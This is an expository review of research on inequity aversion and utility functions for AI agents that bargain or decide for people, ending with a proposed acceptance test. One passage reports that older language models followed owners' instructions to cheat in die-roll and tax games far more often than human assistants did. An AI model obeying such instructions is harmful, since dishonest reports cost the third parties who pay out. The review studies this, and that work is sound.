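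The Danish and German populations differ from each other about as much as some student samples differ from the public, so being a student isn't the only thing that matters. When researchers repeated the test with the German panel two years later, they classified 68 percent as inequality-averse, up from 65. This suggests that the share in the population is fairly stable, but it doesn't show that the same individuals stayed in the same group.

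### Did Fehr and Schmidt choose parameters to fit?

In 2005, Shaked, an economist at the University of Bonn, emailed more than 300 game theorists a pamphlet attacking Fehr and Schmidt's theory of inequity aversion. The pamphlet, *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion* (Shaked, 2005), accused them of presenting their evidence misleadingly. Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, later used the theory as a case study of why the field needed stricter standards.

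The remaining criticism concerns the distribution of α and β. In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt chose one that was consistent with results from ultimatum games and argued that it also roughly explained behavior in several other games. Ultimatum games don't determine a unique distribution, so the critics objected that this wasn't a real test. They also pointed out that Fehr and Schmidt used different numbers in three later papers on employment contracts.

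| | α | β | Share of people | Acceptance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 paper | 0 | 0 | 30% | 0% |
| | 0.5 | 0.25 | 30% | 25% |
| | 1 | 0.6 | 30% | 33% |
| | 4 | 0.6 | 10% | 44% |
| Later papers | 0 | 0 | 60% | 0% |
| | 2 | 0.6 | 40% | 40% |

Fehr and Schmidt (2009) replied in *On Inequity Aversion* that they had never claimed the distribution was unique and had called their original test "rather crude". They said they had merged the four types into two because the contract games were too tedious to solve otherwise, and that they had kept the same two types in all three papers. Those papers used the theory to interpret results, not to test it.

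Fehr and Schmidt also defended the theory's usefulness. In one contract experiment, it predicted an average wage of 15.0 and an average effort of 5.4, and the observed averages were 15.0 and 5.2. It did less well on bonuses, predicting 6.2 where employers paid 10.4. They acknowledged that it was worse at predicting individuals, some of whom paid a bonus for a given effort in one round and not in another. They criticised the alternative that Binmore and Shaked favoured, in which the framing of an experiment triggers one of many social norms, because a theory that doesn't specify which norm applies can fit any result after the fact.

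Eckel and Gintis (2010) defended the theory by citing many other experiments. Binmore and Shaked, in a rejoinder also called *Experimental Economics*, answered that neither reply had disputed their facts. The replies did leave the numbers largely undisputed, though Fehr and Schmidt firmly denied having changed them to suit new data.

The critics have the better argument about testing. If researchers may choose any distribution that fits one game, finding one that also roughly fits a few others shows only that the theory is flexible enough to fit them. The chosen numbers were not necessarily bad, though. The distribution of α that Blanco and colleagues measured was very close to the one assumed in 1999, but β was higher, with 56 percent of people above 0.5 rather than 40 percent.

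Merging the types may be harmless in a model of employment, but it changes which offer is best for an agent that bargains. A selfish proposer does best against the 1999 population by offering a third of the money, which 90 percent of people accept. With the later population, it earns the same on average whether it offers 40 percent or next to nothing. A designer should therefore fix the parameters before seeing the test data and report how much the agent's behaviour changes under other parameters that fit equally well.

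### Where the evidence stands

Fehr and Charness conclude that most people in the general population are either inequality-averse or altruistic. They also accept that models based only on the distribution of payoffs can't explain the effects of intentions. Fehr isn't a neutral judge of inequity aversion, since he helped develop the theory, but the review's broad samples are much larger than those available during the dispute.

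The review also describes a more successful transfer between situations. People classified as selfish when dividing unearned money also behaved very selfishly when dividing earned money. Seventy percent of those classified as altruistic and 60 percent of those classified as inequality-averse took merit into account, for example by giving more to a better performer. In both tasks one person divides money and nobody can refuse, whereas the four games at Royal Holloway involved different motives. A fitted function seems to transfer reasonably well between situations that are similar in this way and poorly between others.

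A designer would want to know what each person considers fair and how strongly they care about it, but Fehr and Charness list how to estimate both for each individual as an open problem.

### Detecting and repairing a failure

A designer can look for most of these failures with small experiments that change one thing at a time and keep the payoffs the same.

| Sign | Likely cause | Repair | Cost |
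|---|---|---|---|
| Totals are right but individual predictions are no better than a blanket rule | Different motives in different games | Ask each person about a similar decision | A few questions per person; parameters no longer carry over between tasks |
| Offers above half, or offers that change with the partner's wealth | Priority | Add a priority and a weight | One more fact about each person, which people may misreport |
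| Refusals change with the proposer's alternatives | Intentions | Add a kindness term | Records of unused options and beliefs; several possible equilibria |
| Choices change when people earn the money | Merit | Add a fair share, with several types of people | Separate measures of effort and luck; still fairly easy to read |
| Choices change with the description | Wording | Fit on the wording the agent will use, or add a term for it | Each extra wording needs its own data; payoffs alone no longer determine utility |
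| Giving drops when taking is possible | Added options | Fit on the full set of options the agent will offer | Data for every important set of options; an outcome no longer has a single utility |
| Errors are much larger for some groups of users | Unrepresentative sample | Recruit actual users and refit | Money and time, but no extra terms |

Recruiting actual users is often the best place to start, because it doesn't make the function more complex. Using the real wording and options also avoids adding complexity if the agent will do only one job. Adding terms to the function makes more sense for an agent that has to work in many settings, since the designer can't collect data for each one.

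A term should be added to the function only if it improves predictions for people and situations left out of the fit. The resulting function should also outperform the simple alternatives, which anyone can understand. If the function is the agent's own goal, the designer also has to decide whether the agent should respond to the new factor. People cooperate less when a game is called "Wall Street", and a model of people should include that effect, but few owners would want their agent to cooperate less because someone had renamed the task.

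## Testing the agents against what people expect of them

Suppose a utility function predicts each person's choices perfectly, in any game and under any wording. An agent given this function as its goal would do exactly what its owner would have done, but the owner may still object. Some of the copied choices were slips, or came from a caution that makes sense for a person but not for a program. People also sometimes make choices that they themselves think are wrong, and the owner may expect a machine to behave differently from a person.

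This objection matters when the function is the agent's own goal or a rule for dividing things among people, but not when the agent only uses it to predict what people will do. Several experiments have measured how much behaviour, expectation and approval differ from one another.

### Caution and wavering

Caution may explain why many proposers in the harshest Tilburg ultimatum game took a guaranteed 50 points instead of making a risky offer worth about 64 on average. An agent that makes 100 such offers for its owner faces much less risk, because its average will very probably fall between 57 and 71. If the agent copies the owner's single choice every time, it gives up about 14 points per deal on average. The owner may want that only if they made the choice out of fairness.

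Slips are harder to remove, because it's often unclear which of a person's answers are slips. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise.

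In the larger of two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to be included. They gave their own most common answer more than 99 percent of the time on three easy questions, and 86 to 88 percent of the time on three hard ones. One hard question was a choice between an underweight patient who would gain 10 years of life and had an elderly dependant, and an obese patient who would gain 20 years and had none. All but five of the 52 people changed their answer to at least one repeated question.

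These percentages are less impressive than they look, because the measure counts whichever answer came up more often, so someone who tossed a coin would score about 59 percent. The averages and their spread imply that two answers from the same person to the same hard question differed about one time in five. An agent that always gives the same answer can therefore match at most 86 to 88 percent of people's answers to these questions.

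Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. They took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 in the question about the underweight patient, for example. They also changed their minds more often when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, as expected under the logit model. This is a problem for designers, because these close calls also reveal the most about someone's weights.

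Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on 80 percent of all possible pairs of patients, and models of two different people agreed on 73 percent. The gap may be small partly because each same-person model used only one session and so contained more error, while the models of different people used all of each person's sessions. When the researchers simulated people who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models from separate sessions agreed 89 percent of the time. Fitting error could therefore account for more than half of the disagreement between models of the same person.

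### Answers meant to teach

People can also change their answers on purpose when they know an agent is learning from them. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people respond to 24 offers for splitting $10 in ultimatum games. Half the offers came from other people and half from an AI. The researchers told about half the participants that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session. This group refused more offers of $1 to $3 than the control group (p = 0.01), but about as many offers of $4 to $6.

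These participants may simply have wanted better offers for themselves later, so a second experiment, with 335 people, added a group who knew that only other people would meet the AI. This group refused low offers about as often as those who expected to meet the AI themselves, and both groups refused significantly more often than the control group. The test statistics imply that the difference from the control group was about 0.4 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.6 to 0.7 in the second.

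Refusing cost people very little. The researchers paid out 5 percent of the amount from one randomly drawn round, so turning down 3 dollars cost 15 cents if that round was drawn, or 0.6 cents on average. People might teach less generously if refusing cost them more.

In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) reported the same shift across five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU. The researchers also invited participants back and told them that their answers would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI earlier still refused more low offers, so collecting the data had changed their later behavior. The researchers interpret this as a habit, though some people may have wanted to be consistent.

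The shift can change a fitted function a lot. If someone always refuses 2 dollars and accepts 4, accepting 3 dollars in an ordinary game puts their α between 0.33 and 0.75. If they refuse 3 dollars because an AI is learning, the same formula puts it between 0.75 and 2. An agent meant to predict this person's choices should use the first range, or it will offer 4 dollars when they would accept 3. The second range reflects more of how the person wants a proposer to behave, but only indirectly, because refusing is a way of punishing a proposer and the researchers hadn't told participants how the AI would learn from it.

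Someone who punishes a stingy proposer may also not want an agent that refuses stingy offers on their behalf. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI responder that would later answer proposals from them or from other participants. By accepting low offers, they could have earned more immediately and trained a responder that was easier to exploit later. They still refused unfair offers. The researchers conclude that participants relied on intuition instead of working out what would pay. Participants may instead have wanted the agent to stand up to unfair treatment, which a designer could check by asking them.

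### Acting through a machine

An owner can also instruct an agent directly, and how people give instructions affects what they ask for. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, studied a social dilemma involving self-driving cars, with 1,225 volunteers according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). People cooperated more when they programmed their cars than when they drove themselves. The researchers attribute this to the immediate reward for selfishness being less prominent when someone sets the rules in advance. Gratch said in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* that they had expected the opposite, because earlier work on human go-betweens suggested that people become more selfish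 when they act through others.

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* supports the finding with a different game, in which a group risks a loss if its members contribute too little. Groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when people delegated their decisions to an artificial agent. Participants wrongly believed that artificial agents would contribute less.

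Delegating to a program made people less honest in a study by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent per point they reported. The true rolls added up to 35, so someone who reported all sixes could earn an extra 25 cents. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a program in one of three ways.

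| How people reported or gave instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | 75% |
| Chose examples to train the program | 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | 15% |

A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same percentages. Köbis and colleagues think that examples and dials let people benefit from cheating without having to ask for it explicitly.

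The last row may overstate the effect. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so someone who picked a setting at random would count as honest 14 percent of the time. The main results also held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead, but a careless choice near the middle of the dial would raise those too. The drop from 95 to 75 percent is harder to explain by careless choices, because writing a rule for each roll made it clear what the program would do.

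The two lines of research conflict less than they seem to. Planning ahead can make people more considerate, while a vague instruction can give them an excuse to be dishonest. The victims also differed, since a selfish driver hurts other participants and an exaggerated die roll costs only the experimenters. A designer who lets owners tune an agent with a slider from "fair" to "profitable" would recreate the condition in which people were least honest. It seems better to ask owners about specific cases, such as whether the agent should offer a stranger 30 or 50 percent.

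An owner's explicit instructions don't settle whether an agent should follow them. Köbis and colleagues gave other people and four older language models written instructions for the die task and for a game about declaring income, where the tax went to the Red Cross. People told to cheat as much as possible obeyed only about 25 to 40 percent of the time, although obeying paid better. The models obeyed about 95 percent of the time in the die task and 60 percent in the tax game. An agent that perfectly followed its owner's wishes would do things that most human assistants in these experiments refused to do.

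### Other standards for machines

People who deal with an agent also have expectations of it. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) examined these expectations in three studies, in which 501 people played a game called Coins with artificial agents. Two players of different colours move around a room and collect coins. A player earns one point for any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Each player gains by taking every coin in reach, but both score higher if they take only coins of their own colour.

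The researchers trained selfish agents and agents with a social value orientation of 45 degrees, which weight both players' rewards equally. They also made clumsy versions of both by replacing half of their actions. After each one-minute game, participants rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent the agent seemed. People in the first two studies, about 100 in each, played with all four agents and said which they preferred. In the third, 301 people each played with one agent, then chose whether to play another round with it or alone. Points were worth real money throughout.

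The table shows what share of the variation in people's preferences each kind of information explained. The two columns use different statistics, so numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Information used | Preferred agent, first study | Choice to play again, third study |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's score | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Which agent it was | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Perceived warmth and competence | 0.44 | 0.24 |

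Perceived warmth predicted people's preferences among agents better than perceived competence did. In the third study, each unit of warmth multiplied the odds of playing again by 2.1, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 68 percent. Competence had no significant effect in that study, and in the first two, people slightly preferred agents that seemed less competent. Warmth and competence still predicted preferences after McKee and colleagues accounted for the score.

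This is encouraging for designers who build social preferences into agents, because the agents with a weight on the other player's reward seemed much warmer. But the ratings and the choices came from the same people within minutes of each other, so both may partly reflect a general liking for the agent. We also can't tell which weight people would like best, because the researchers tried only 0 and 45 degrees. Some participants felt guilty about how easy the generous agents were to exploit.

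People don't necessarily treat an agent well because they like it. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, had 1,152 people play prisoner's dilemmas with other people or with agents based on language models. Each person played ten rounds, with a new partner every time, and could exchange messages before choosing. The researchers gave the agents one of three personalities:

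- **Selfish:** it cares only about its own payoff.
- **Cooperative:** it aims to help its partner.
- **Fair:** it balances its own interest and the group's, with slightly more weight on its own.

When people knew they were playing with a machine, they cooperated with the fair agents about as much as with other people, but about half a standard deviation less with the cooperative agents and about one standard deviation less with the selfish ones. Many took advantage of the cooperative agents, even though people rated both the cooperative and the fair agents as more trustworthy, likeable and fair than human partners.

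Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke a promise to cooperate, as the fair agents did. This doesn't show that breaking promises is useful, because the agents that broke promises at different rates mostly had different personalities too, and something else about the fair agents may explain their success. The researchers also didn't ask participants whether they approved of an agent that breaks its word.

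Other experiments confirm that functions fitted to games between people may not carry over to machines. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that people in five games made choices that lowered payoffs more often when their partner was an AI than when it was a human. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, the 1,198 participants cared much more about a machine's payoff if they knew that a human would receive it. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with people, while participants in Japan cooperated equally with both. Treiman and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference between responses to human and AI proposers. They suggest that participants may have felt little toward the human partners, who appeared only as outlines on a screen.

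Most of this research measures how people treat machines, rather than how they think machines should behave. The finding in the title of *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) comes closer to the second, but people can expect behavior without approving of it. For example, someone may expect a sales agent to drive a hard bargain and dislike it for doing so.

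### Choices people disapprove of

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should get a kidney. Participants imagined they were on a hospital committee that sets the rules. They said which facts about patients should count, chose between patients in three pairs and explained their choices aloud. Two of the pairs came from Boerstler and colleagues' hard questions.

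Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about which facts mattered while explaining their views. One had said that a patient's ability to work should not count, then relied on it as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some of them wanted more information that might have changed their answers. Recording only the final choices would have missed these changes and doubts.

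A few people mistrusted their own judgement and hoped that an AI would be more objective. They noticed, for example, that being a parent made them favour patients with children. A utility function fitted perfectly to their choices would include the bias they wanted to get rid of. Others, by contrast, feared that a machine would decide without empathy. A designer can't settle this by collecting more choices between patients, because people disagree about which parts of those choices a machine should copy.

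The interviews show that the problem is real for some people and that a conversation can reveal it, but they can't show how common such views are. There were only 20 interviews, the participants' choices affected no real patients, and the interviewers had told them at the start that the study was about whether AI could help. Keswani and colleagues also noticed that people often confused how they had decided with how they thought a policy should decide. A questionnaire therefore needs separate questions about the two.

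### Can preferences stand for values?

Some philosophers and computer scientists think better preference data wouldn't be enough to align AI with human values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues criticise the assumptions that preferences adequately represent human values and that AI should satisfy those preferences. They argue that preferences leave out the content of values, that a single utility number can't represent values with no common measure, and that the theory of rational choice doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of assistant, and that everyone affected should negotiate those standards.

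In the kidney interviews, some participants counted heavy drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney, while others did so because they held the patient responsible for the illness. Both groups would choose a light drinker over a heavy drinker, and a fitted function would give drinking the same negative weight. But they would disagree about a patient who used to drink heavily and has stopped for good, and a designer who knows only the weight can't tell what either group would want in that case.

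To illustrate the point about a common measure, suppose someone can't choose between a patient who would gain 10 years of life and has a child, and one who would gain 20 years and has none. If the two options were exactly equal in value, one extra year for the first patient should settle the choice, but many people would still be unable to choose. A utility function has to rank the first patient above, below or equal to the second, and none of these rankings matches their preferences.

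A defender of utility functions can reply that the logit model already allows for hesitation. An extra year raises the chance of choosing the first patient from 50 percent to slightly more, which is hard to distinguish from real indecision. This is a good reply if the aim is to predict choices, but it is much weaker if an agent has to decide for someone, because the agent will act on a tiny difference in utility when the person would say that they don't know. Boerstler and colleagues make the related point that the patients care who gets the kidney even if the person choosing is merely indifferent.

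Another reply is to include the reasons in the function. With separate terms for past drinking and expected future drinking, the function can distinguish the two groups in the kidney example. This works only for reasons the designer has thought of. Half of the interviewees used cut-offs or similar rules, such as treating one child and two children alike, and some let the importance of one fact depend on another. Keswani and colleagues doubt that any manageable list of rules could cover every case.

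A designer can also ask people to judge the agent directly, rather than infer what they want from their own choices. Koster and colleagues let players vote on redistribution rules, and McKee and colleagues let people choose whether to continue with an agent. This approach avoids assuming that people want a machine to do what they would do. But people judge only what they see, and they may like an agent for bad reasons. When Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent based on its earlier reports, people preferred dishonest agents, which would earn them more. McKee and colleagues accept that measuring preferences doesn't solve the problem of aligning AI with human values. They also warn that a measure of liking may stop being reliable once developers train agents to maximise it.

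The remaining option is to fit the choices people make after thinking and talking them over. In the kidney interviews, this would mean using the answer someone gave after noticing the conflict with their earlier statement. This brings the data closer to what people approve of, but takes perhaps an hour per person. Someone still has to decide when the reflection is finished and which arguments people should hear, and those decisions can influence the result. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we cannot identify a person's goals from any amount of behaviour without some assumption about their mistakes. Reflection lets people point out some of their own mistakes, which seems a better basis for that assumption than a designer's guess.

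Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' argument is strongest against using a fitted function as an agent's whole goal, and it barely applies to using the function for prediction. Their alternative also needs data, because someone has to ask the people affected whether they accept a standard such as "a sales agent may bargain hard but must not lie", and they will sometimes disagree. A designer could use such standards to rule out actions and the fitted function to choose among the rest.

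### An acceptance test

The test below combines the methods that worked in these studies and applies them to a hypothetical agent that negotiates delivery times between a shop and its customers. The participants should not have helped train the agent, since helping to train it can change how they respond, and they should know that it is a machine.

**1. Held-out cases.** The designer sets aside about 40 situations that were not used to fit the utility function. Many should be cases where the agent departs from a simple rule, such as "split the inconvenience equally". One group of people says what they would do in each case, another what they expect the agent to do, and a third what it ought to do. Using separate groups keeps people from adjusting one answer to fit another. If the agent matches the first group but not the third, the utility function models people's behavior well but is a poor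 goal for the agent.

**2. Partner choice.** Customers and shop staff use the agent for real deals, then choose whether to keep it, switch to a rival agent or use none. The last option matters because, in Köbis and colleagues' later experiments, 74 percent of the participants who had tried delegation said they would rather do the task themselves next time. Both customers and staff have to take part, since a shop may be happy with an agent that misleads its customers. The designer should also record everyone's earnings, to check whether people prefer the agent itself or just the money. With about 200 people choosing between two agents, the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true preference of 60 to 40.

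**3. Reasons for rejection.** Everyone who turns down the agent, or says it acted wrongly, explains why in their own words before seeing any list of possible reasons. The same complaint rate can call for different repairs. If customers say the agent ignored a medical appointment, the utility function lacks a term for it. If they say it offered too little, a weight may be wrong. If they think no machine should make this decision, changing the weights won't help. The interviewer should also ask participants whether they would have objected if a person had done the same thing, to learn whether they hold the agent to a different standard.

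**4. Repetition over time.** Two weeks later, the people who judged what the agent ought to do answer a quarter of the cases again, in a different order. The designer compares how often they agree with the agent to how often they repeat their own earlier judgements. If they repeat their judgements 80 percent of the time and agree with the agent 78 percent of the time, most of the disagreement may come from their own inconsistency, although an agent that knew each person's usual answer could do somewhat better than 80 percent. If they agree with the agent only 60 percent of the time, it is probably getting something wrong. Someone who goes back and forth between answers is undecided, while someone who changes once, gives a reason and keeps the new answer has probably reconsidered. It takes at least a third round to tell the two apart.

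The designer should fix the passing scores before the test and report them separately for each group of users, because a high average can hide a group that the agent treats badly. In some cases, people will probably keep wavering or disagreeing about what the agent should do. The agent could pass those decisions to a person, which would fit the views of the 17 kidney interviewees who wanted AI used cautiously and under substantial human supervision.
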